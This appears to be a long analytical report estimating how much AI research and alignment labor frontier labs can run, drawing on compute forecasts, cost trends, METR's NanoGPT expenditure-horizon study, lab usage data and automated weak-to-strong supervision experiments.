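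The fleet's output is about 6 trillion tokens a day, less than a third of what Epoch estimated for all of OpenAI's models in October 2025. The forecast converts so few tokens into a large workforce because it assumes a high capability per token. Epoch's median for GPT-5 implies a capability per token of 0.09, at which the same output would equal about 2 million people. Dean's model is a "superhuman coder", so 0.09 would be far too low for its programming, though it might not be for the rest of its research.

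The table gives the forecast for each quarter of 2027. The last column extends the calculation above to the later quarters.

| Quarter of 2027 | Inference chips | Model size (parameters) | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Nominal researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 24 million |
| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 40 million |
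| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 63 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 90 million |

Dean expects better algorithms to shrink the model to a fifth of its size over the year while making it much more capable. Output per chip rises by only 50%, which makes sense if each instance runs on ten chips, because the chips then read mostly context rather than weights. The forecast's summary gives about a million copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. That would be 200 million nominal researcher-equivalents, more than twice the figure in the table's last row.

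All these figures depend on an assumption about how the company divides its compute. In the forecast, the leading company uses 1% of its compute to run AI researchers in 2024, 4% in 2026 and 6% throughout 2027. Dean keeps the share from going higher because the company would have plenty of research labor but too little compute for experiments. The share for experiments rises from 14% to 35% over 2027. If the company gave 12% to AI researchers instead of 6%, it could run twice as many copies at the same speed.

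Dean assumes that 3% of this labor would go to alignment, which would be 720,000 of the first quarter's 24 million.

### When speed is worth more than copies

Some reasoning has to happen in order, so adding copies doesn't speed it up. Suppose an AI needs 10 million tokens to work through a long proof about a training method, and each step depends on the one before. This takes 62 hours at 45 tokens a second, 12 hours at 230, and two hours at 1,350. Other copies could try different proofs in the meantime.

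This makes speed especially valuable before a deadline. Suppose a laboratory plans to train a much more capable model in three months, and its alignment team needs an answer that would take one person 20 years of sequential thinking. In three months, a copy running at 45 tokens a second does about four years of human thinking, so even 440,000 such copies would miss the deadline. A copy at 230 tokens a second does 20 years, which is just enough. A copy at 1,350 does almost 120 years, which leaves time for several failed approaches.

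Few alignment problems are this purely sequential. Much of the work consists of independent tasks, such as searching thousands of conversations for signs of deception or trying many variants of a test. For these tasks, total output matters more than the speed of each copy, and the slow configuration produces about 15 times as much as the fast one on Dean's thousand chips.

Speed also helps little when a researcher spends most of the time waiting for experiments. Suppose an AI needs a million tokens to design an experiment and interpret the results, and the training run in between takes a week. Going from 45 to 1,350 tokens a second cuts the thinking time from six hours to 12 minutes, but shortens the whole cycle by only about 3%. Waiting for a person to review each result limits the gain in the same way.

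A laboratory can run fast copies for sequential problems and slow copies for everything else at the same time. It can also buy different hardware. Cerebras, an American company, makes a wafer-sized chip with 21,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth but only 44 GB of memory. AI 2027 estimates that each chip costs $2 million to $3 million. A single instance of a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 114 of these chips to hold its weights, at a cost of roughly $230 million to $340 million, not counting the memory needed for context.

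Dean guesses that companies will value copies and speed about equally through 2027, then lean toward speed in 2028 because each additional copy will add less than the one before. This guess covers AI researchers in general. Speed might matter more for alignment research if, as some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reportedly think, it depends more on long, deep thinking than capabilities research does, and if the fast copies are good at such thinking.

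### The forecast against the hardware of 2026

So far, the supply of compute has stayed close to Dean's forecast. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and The Decoder reported more than 15 million in January 2026. Dean also expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, but Epoch's figure for the most recent year is 2.6. At that rate, 15 million would become 39 million by the end of 2026, just under the 40 million Dean forecast.

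The leading company's compute is also growing roughly as forecast. Dean expected it to grow 3.4-fold a year and to average 4 million H100-equivalents during 2026. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's computing power had been growing around fourfold a year. OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and if that stock triples or quadruples in 2026, it will average 3.2 to 3.8 million over the year. But OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, compared with the $30 billion Dean expected.

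Nobody has announced an inference chip like the one in the forecast, but there are more alternatives to Nvidia than in early 2025. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPUs now match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per token in some tests.

Without the special chip, the company would have to run its AI researchers on something like GB300 racks. Each rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s, so the first-quarter budget of 400,000 H100-equivalents would cover about 2,200 racks. Together, these would have less than half the memory bandwidth of Dean's 4,000 chips. If the company spread each instance over ten racks, 300,000 copies could run at no more than about 150 tokens a second, and less in practice because communication between racks is slow. Arithmetic capacity would no longer be a problem, since the racks have far more of it relative to their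 memory bandwidth than Dean's chips do.

H100-equivalents can't capture this difference because they measure only arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* describes it as a way to compare chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s. Li used the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to measure the growth in agent capacity. Each H100-equivalent could run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Dean's chip has twice an H100's bandwidth for the same arithmetic. If the trend continues, ordinary chips could also make a twofold gain in about 15 months, though the index measures more than bandwidth.

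Nvidia reports much larger gains. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) says that the company's new Vera Rubin racks produce up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300 racks when running coding agents, which is the best case in Nvidia's own measurements. Dean expected a Rubin chip to have 2.4 times the bandwidth of a B200, so bandwidth alone would not explain a 30-fold gain. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a benchmark that could test such claims by measuring how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while each one meets a set speed.

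The size of the model is harder to check. Dean started from an estimate that GPT-4o has 200 billion active parameters. Training compute was expected to grow 1,000-fold from GPT-4, so Dean multiplied by the square root of 1,000 to get 6.3 trillion, then rounded up to 10 trillion. But Epoch estimates that GPT-5, released a few months after the forecast, has only 50 to 300 billion active parameters. If the leading models of 2027 are also much smaller than Dean expected, the same chips could run far more copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound on the number of AI agents that could soon exist worldwide at nearly 2 billion, but this assumes they run on cheap models, which would presumably do worse at hard research.

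## What happens to the count when hard problems need more computation?

A model can often get a better answer by computing for longer. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, check its work, or make many attempts and keep the best one. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as many tokens.

Extra computation can also substitute for a bigger training run. Epoch AI has estimated that using about 1,000 times as much compute on each task improves a model roughly as much as using 100 times as much to train it. A laboratory willing to use that much compute could therefore get expert-level work, at least on some problems, before it has a model that does such work with less. But the same chips could then do only a thousandth as many tasks, so Davidson's 30 million copies of GPT-6 would complete only as many as 30,000 copies normally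 would.

Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the first human-level models will have less impact if companies use the extra computation mainly in deployment. The effect could be different if companies use it in training instead. Answers that took a lot of computation to produce can be used to train a later model, which might then produce similar answers with less computation.

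### From millions of researchers to 20,000

Greenblatt estimated how scarce the first expert-level AI might be. He started from OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, about $5 billion, or $570,000 an hour. He expected this to triple every year, because developers' compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year while the amount of compute a dollar buys was growing about 1.5-fold. After three years, OpenAI would be spending about $15 million an hour.

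He then supposed that the first AI to match top human experts costs ten times as much as they do. A human expert costs $300 an hour in his calculation, so the AI costs $3,000 for the same amount of work:

$15 million an hour ÷ $300 an hour ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 researcher-equivalents

The money would pay for 50,000 human experts at any given moment, or 5,000 AI workers if each costs ten times as much. The last step multiplies the AI count by four because the AIs work around the clock. Earlier estimates put the workforce in the tens or hundreds of millions.

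Greenblatt chose the tenfold cost as an illustration and called the estimate low-effort. That cost implies a very low capability per token. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, $3,000 buys 300 million tokens, about 10,000 times the 30,000 tokens that a human thinks in an hour by Epoch's estimate. Each AI token would therefore be worth about a ten-thousandth of a human one.

The 20,000 is also generous in one respect, since it assumes the company spends its whole compute budget on AI researchers, leaving none for customers, training or experiments.

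### The calculation with 2026 budgets

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, slightly more than the $45 billion that Greenblatt's trend implies. That comes to $5.7 million an hour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, or about $4.5 million an hour. The table repeats Greenblatt's calculation with these budgets, again assuming that all the money goes to AI researchers.

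| Cost of AI relative to a human expert | Greenblatt's budget ($15 million an hour) | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20,000 | 7,600 | 6,000 |
| Equal | 200,000 | 76,000 | 60,000 |
| One-tenth | 2 million | 760,000 | 600,000 |

Even if AI cost a tenth as much as a human expert, neither company could have paid for a million researcher-equivalents in 2026.

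Greenblatt set aside the possibility that demand for AI would push up the price of compute, but Anthropic has already faced something similar. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended prospectus that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came from short-term contracts. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. A laboratory that suddenly wanted thousands more AI researchers would probably have to pay the short-term price. If that price were 50% higher, each extra dollar would buy a third less labor than the table suggests.

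### A few experts or many assistants

A laboratory that can run expert-level AI might still prefer to run weaker AI. Greenblatt points out that using less computation per task lets the same chips finish more tasks, or finish them sooner. The best number of expert-level workers could even be zero, depending on how quickly the returns to extra computation diminish.

Suppose the expert-level AI costs ten times as much as a human expert, and a weaker one costs a hundredth as much. OpenAI's 2026 budget would pay for 7,600 expert-level AIs or 7.6 million weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, far fewer than the nearly 2 billion possible with cheap models.

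Much depends on whether a research problem is outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score the results reliably. Suppose the weaker AI solves a problem once in every 200 attempts. If a program can recognize a correct solution, the weaker AI needs 200 attempts on average, which together cost a fifth as much as having the expert-level AI solve the problem once. But if only the expert-level AI can recognize a correct solution, and checking an attempt costs a tenth as much as having it solve the problem, checking 200 attempts costs 20 times as much as having it solve the problem itself.

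In alignment research, the cheap workers could tune a tool for reading a model's internal states, reproduce published experiments, or search for prompts that make a model misbehave. A laboratory would want the experts to look for flaws in an argument that a system is safe, or to judge whether a training method will still work on a much more capable model. It could also have the experts choose the experiments and interpret surprising results while the cheap workers do the rest.

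### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

If agents get more expensive relative to people as their tasks get longer, expert-level research could be very expensive at first. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked for this pattern in METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly rate.

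Ord took the costs from a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with its budget per task. At first the horizon grows faster than the budget, so the hourly cost falls. Past a "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, the horizon grows more slowly than the budget and the hourly cost rises again. The lowest hourly costs ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours.

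Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and near their limits. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He warns that the chart covers only a few models, and that the true costs of OpenAI's newer models could be several times lower because METR estimated them from the price of the older o1.

The method itself probably overstates the cost too. Each budget in the chart is a limit on spending for a single task. A model with a two-hour horizon also completes some four-hour tasks, so the limit must cover those too. Dividing it by two hours then makes two-hour tasks look more expensive than they are. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful attempts at one-to-two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

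By this more direct measure, successful attempts near a model's horizon cost about 3% of what a person would cost, and the share hasn't risen as horizons have grown from minutes to hours. Models may succeed mostly on cheap tasks, so the true share could be higher. At 3%, OpenAI's 2026 budget would buy about 2.5 million researcher-equivalents, which is within Epoch's range for 2025. Like Epoch's estimate, this figure applies only to tasks that models can already do.

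Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference bills. A model may be doing a bigger task, which would also take a person longer, or it may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second makes AI labor less competitive, and according to the post, most progress in 2025 probably didn't depend on it. This argument doesn't answer Ord by itself, since he had already divided by task length, but the 3% figure supports it.

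The post predicts that costs will rise steeply as a model nears the limit of its ability. For example, it suggests that on easily checked problems, eight times as much compute might let a model handle tasks twice as long. A task eight times as long would then take 512 times as much compute, making it 64 times as expensive relative to a human. So a model can be very cheap on today's benchmarks and still cost ten times as much as an expert on the hardest research problems.

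### How long would the scarcity last?

Greenblatt doesn't expect the need for extreme amounts of computation to last long. He told a commenter that three months or less seemed plausible. He noted that GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps about as capable, although OpenAI had trained it only about 1.5 years later. That is roughly a 20-fold fall in cost each year. He acknowledged that he had picked a striking example, but he expected AI to speed up AI research, and he thought a capability that at first takes extreme amounts of computation would have unusually large room for savings.

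Most broader measurements show costs falling more slowly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds that costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year.

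In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing a task falls by a factor of 13 each year. The estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, tracks the cheapest way to complete a task across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a very different result. The quality-adjusted price per token fell only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and not at all in the last six months of that period. Zhu's data don't establish any decline in the price per completed task.

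Both results can be right, because Zhu tracks list prices across the whole market, while Epoch tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score. A laboratory running its own models is closer to Epoch's case, since it can choose the cheapest method and doesn't pay list prices. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

| Estimate | Fall in cost per year | Time for costs to fall tenfold |
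|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per token | 40% | 4.5 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Greenblatt's example | 20-fold | 9 months |

The AI in Greenblatt's calculation costs ten times as much as a human, so its cost would have to fall tenfold to match. For that to happen in three months, costs would have to fall at a rate of 10,000-fold a year, far faster than any of these measurements. Even if costs fell 13-fold and spending tripled every year, the number of researcher-equivalents would still take seven or eight months to grow tenfold, and about 15 months to grow from 20,000 to 2 million.

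AI could shorten this by speeding up the search for efficiency improvements. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically AI-accelerated progress. But existing measurements could also overstate how easy future savings will be. Many rely on benchmarks, where Epoch AI says small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well. Epoch AI also suspects that models below a certain size can't have strong general abilities.

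The savings from a cheaper model can vary by task. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, a flagship model released eleven weeks earlier at five times the price per token. Luna did better in seven of ten comparisons on agentic and professional work. But it did worse on competition mathematics, and it scored 41% on a test of recalling information from long texts, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. Even at a fifth of the price, Luna may not save money on research that requires an agent to recall what it has read.

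### What scarcity would mean for alignment

If the company in Greenblatt's calculation divided its compute as in Dean's forecast, 6% of it would run 1,200 expert-level AI researchers. Of those, 3%, or 36, would work on alignment. The forecast has 720,000 working on alignment.

Thirty-six researchers would need almost seven months to complete a research agenda that takes 20 researcher-years. If alignment got 30% of the labor instead, 360 researchers could finish in about three weeks, provided the work could be split among them.

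A company might reasonably consider waiting to do alignment research until AI is cheaper. If costs fell tenfold and its budget tripled over the next year, the same 3% share would pay for 1,080 researchers instead of 36, and they could do a year of the smaller group's work in 12 days. The company could even argue for putting nearly all the early experts on making AI cheaper, since this would leave more labor for alignment later.

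Waiting for expert-level AI labor to become abundant is a problem because the same improvements would make more powerful systems affordable. Greenblatt expects that by then laboratories may also have a small amount of substantially superhuman labor. Alignment researchers would need to make progress before that point, and for much of that time they would have only the scarce early expert-level AIs to help them.

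## What have laboratories and evaluators measured in AI research?

In 2026, companies began to publish data on how their own researchers use agents, which allows a first check on the forecasts. Some of the figures are counts of agent work hours or finished tasks, and a few are estimates of how much faster AI itself is improving.

### Hours and spending at OpenAI

Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as many hours as people worked. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and OpenAI put the 90th percentile above $7,000. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the October figures from OpenAI's next report.

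| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 | Hours |
| Median spending per researcher per day | $600 (August) | $2,400 | Dollars of agent use |
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks, unaided | 23% (March) | 46% | Task output |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% (March) | 35% | Task output |

The 5.7 agent-workdays measure how long agents ran, so they don't mean that each researcher gained the equivalent of 5.7 colleagues. According to The Rundown AI, over two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working simultaneously at the busiest point of an average day. If a researcher sets four agents on the same bug and keeps the best fix, the total runtime quadruples but only one bug is fixed. An agent that watches a training run all night may log more than a full workday on a task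 an engineer would have done by checking a screen a few times. In its November report, OpenAI lists agent usage under "inputs", separately from outputs such as experiments.

Token counts have grown even faster than runtime. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median token use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, though token use doesn't measure research output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

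Dividing $600 by 3.1 doesn't give the price of an agent-workday, because the $600 describes a researcher in the middle of the distribution, while the 3.1 comes from the whole organization's runtime, much of which may belong to a few heavy users. Suppose that eight researchers out of ten each spend $600 a day and the other two each spend $7,000. The median is $600, but the ten together spend $18,800. If they run 31 agent-workdays, each one costs $606, about three times the $194 that the division gives. The same division with the October figures gives $421, so the price would seem to have doubled in two months.

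### Finished tasks

OpenAI used an AI classifier to measure success in sessions where researchers worked with agents. For OpenAI's September report, the classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many of the more open-ended ones.

These success rates are a better guide to useful work than runtime is. Suppose a researcher hands over ten tasks that would each take them three hours. At October's 46% success rate, agents would finish about 14 hours' worth of work without help. If the researcher needs half an hour to check each result, the net saving is about nine hours, whether the agents ran for ten hours or 200.

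The example is too simple and could err in either direction. A failed attempt can still be useful if a person steps in. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so many tasks fell between full automation and failure. But people also choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from researchers learning what agents are good at. The choice of tasks matters a lot because agents do much better at some, such as checking training runs, than at others.

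A survey in the November report comes closer to valuing a researcher's whole job. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If the cut also lasts three months, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so the agents add about two-thirds of a colleague for each person who remains.

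If $2,400 a day buys two-thirds of a colleague, one researcher-equivalent costs roughly $3,600 a day. At the $300 an hour that Greenblatt assumed for a human expert, an eight-hour day costs $2,400, so AI labor costs about 1.5 times as much as human labor. That is well below Greenblatt's illustrative factor of ten, but far above the 3% calculated from METR's data for successful attempts at self-contained software tasks. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, so its real ratio could be below one. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but the respondents were comparing agents with whole colleagues, including the parts of the job that agents do badly.

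Those parts still include research judgment, which interviewees at OpenAI complained about, along with "AI slop". They said that people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

### At what budget do people become the better buy?

In July 2026 METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure of task output that takes cost into account. It is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more than the human with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

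METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements worth 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each contribution from its code and discussion. This gave 10 hours per 1%, but the model's estimates were too low for the six improvements that METR could check, and correcting for this gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

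The six improvements took 24 hours each on average, but the true figure is probably higher. One contributor also reported around 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over the year. Spread evenly over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each.

METR then ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 H100s and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR retested the solutions, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training the most, by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 sped it up by about 1%. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4% speed-up.

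Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so each dollar spent on inference came with roughly two to nine dollars spent on compute for experiments. A researcher-equivalent count based on tokens alone would leave out most of this cost. METR attributes the high share to its setup, which gave the agents constant access to the chips and probably led them to run too many experiments. The comparison is also uneven because the human rate covers only labor. But the contributors spent little on chips, $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, and one of them said that ideas were the bottleneck.

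Cheaper experiments would not raise the horizon much. The improvements that Opus 4.8 found would have cost about $3,750 in human labor. Even if its whole run had been free, people with a budget above $3,750 would have done better. The assumed cost of human progress matters far more:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
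| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted the changes that produced roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Several of the rejected changes depended too closely on the exact accuracy target. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs" that would help little with other models.

METR concluded that autonomous agents had made little difference to NanoGPT so far. It did not test people working with agents, which is how laboratories mostly use them. Newer models may also do much better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR thought in November that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

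### Why running an agent twice does not double the gain

METR uses an apple-picking model to explain why spending $2,000 on an agent doesn't produce twice the gain of spending $1,000, even if the agent achieves more than a person at $1,000. The possible improvements to a program are like apples on a tree, and agents can reach only the low ones. They pick these quickly, so a second agent finds the low branches already stripped. People pick more slowly but can reach higher.

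Suppose agents can find improvements worth 2% in total, and they find half of what is left with every $1,000 spent. People make steady progress at METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%.

| Budget | Agent's total improvement | Human's total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.75% | 1.2% |
| $4,000 | 1.88% | 1.6% |
| $5,000 | 1.94% | 2.0% |

The agent's expenditure horizon is just under $5,000, but the company should switch to people after spending $2,000. The agent's third $1,000 would add only 0.25%, while a person would add 0.4% for the same money. The first $2,000 buys agent work that would have cost $3,750 if people had done it, a saving of $1,750. METR thinks this kind of saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, although it is harder to estimate.

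Running two agents side by side has the same problem. If each finds a random half of the reachable improvements for $1,000, together they find three-quarters of them, or 1.5%, which is as much as one agent would have found with $2,000.

The company would do better to give the second agent a different problem, where it could save another $1,750. The value of a large fleet therefore depends on how many such problems a laboratory has. A simple researcher-equivalent count multiplies one agent's result by the number of copies, which assumes that the laboratory never runs out of these problems.

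The model also implies that agents do worse relative to people on problems that other agents have already worked on. METR's starting point included some improvements made by AI, so the test may have understated what the agents could do on problems new to AI.

### What researchers say about their own speed

Researchers' estimates of how much AI helps them are much higher than the NanoGPT result would suggest. In an Anthropic survey from March, the median respondent reported four times as much output with AI (Kwa, 2026). A METR survey of a wider range of engineers and researchers found about a twofold gain. By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

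People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomized trial described in METR's *June August 2025 progress report*, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and Kwa thinks the developers misjudged partly because they were inexperienced with AI, a reason that would not apply to Anthropic's staff. Still, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The reasons included the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

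Even an accurate figure would not convert directly into a headcount. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher who experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. A team of ten would get less done because its members would have to coordinate and wait for each other. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same acceleration however many people it hired.

Kwa started from something easier to record than people's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work contribute equally to research:

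research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of everything else, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8.

In the first section's example, by contrast, extra engineering was useless without more science, so the researcher with ten AI engineers could never work more than twice as fast. Kwa points out that if research at Anthropic worked that way, researchers would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much code, however fast AI made them. The eightfold rise in code suggests that they do get some benefit from the extra code.

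They may also be producing code they don't need. AI tends to write more lines for the same function, and people use it to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that maps all the dependencies between a project's tasks. If Anthropic's code became 1.83 times as wordy, a rough estimate from METR's 2025 trial, the gain would fall to around 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

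Anthropic has also estimated the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the 26% took people no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller because people still have to supervise.

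### How much faster is AI improving?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data, to find out how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The second question matters for the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research advances with AI labor than with human labor alone.

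Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

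Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading is much harder to defend when internal models are included.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Kwa's estimate from code gives a similar figure. Because progress also depends on compute, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers would speed up research and development as a whole by a factor of about 1.8. Cotra infers from METR's results that the gain for researchers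 is much larger, perhaps tenfold, partly because each further improvement takes more work to find.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in August Anthropic told the public the acceleration was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report said it was plausible that the factor exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

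## What does an hour of automated alignment research cost, and what does it produce?

None of these figures separates alignment from the rest of AI research. In 2026 Anthropic also published two experiments in which teams of Claude agents worked only on alignment problems. In both, researchers recorded what the agents cost and compared their results with people's, so we can convert spending on agents into an equivalent amount of human alignment work.

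### Learning from a weak teacher

Once AI systems surpass their trainers' knowledge, people will have to train them with corrections that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, with two AI models. A weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a strong model learns from the labels. Ideally, the strong model learns the intended task despite these mistakes and outperforms the weak model.

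Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well this works:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A student that reaches 65% with the teacher's labels has recovered a quarter of the gap, for a PGR of 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used open models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then took over, with the researchers' code, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that scored their predictions, but no set workflow. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five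 days and 800 agent-hours. The tokens and model training cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of the agents' simpler methods achieved a PGR of 0.75. It compared each of the teacher's labels with the strong model's internal representation of the text, then trained only on the half of the examples where the two matched best.

People still gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. In a second run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a PGR for the second run of almost three times the human result, so a little under 0.7. The starting directions may therefore have accounted for a large part of the final score, although one run of each kind is weak evidence.

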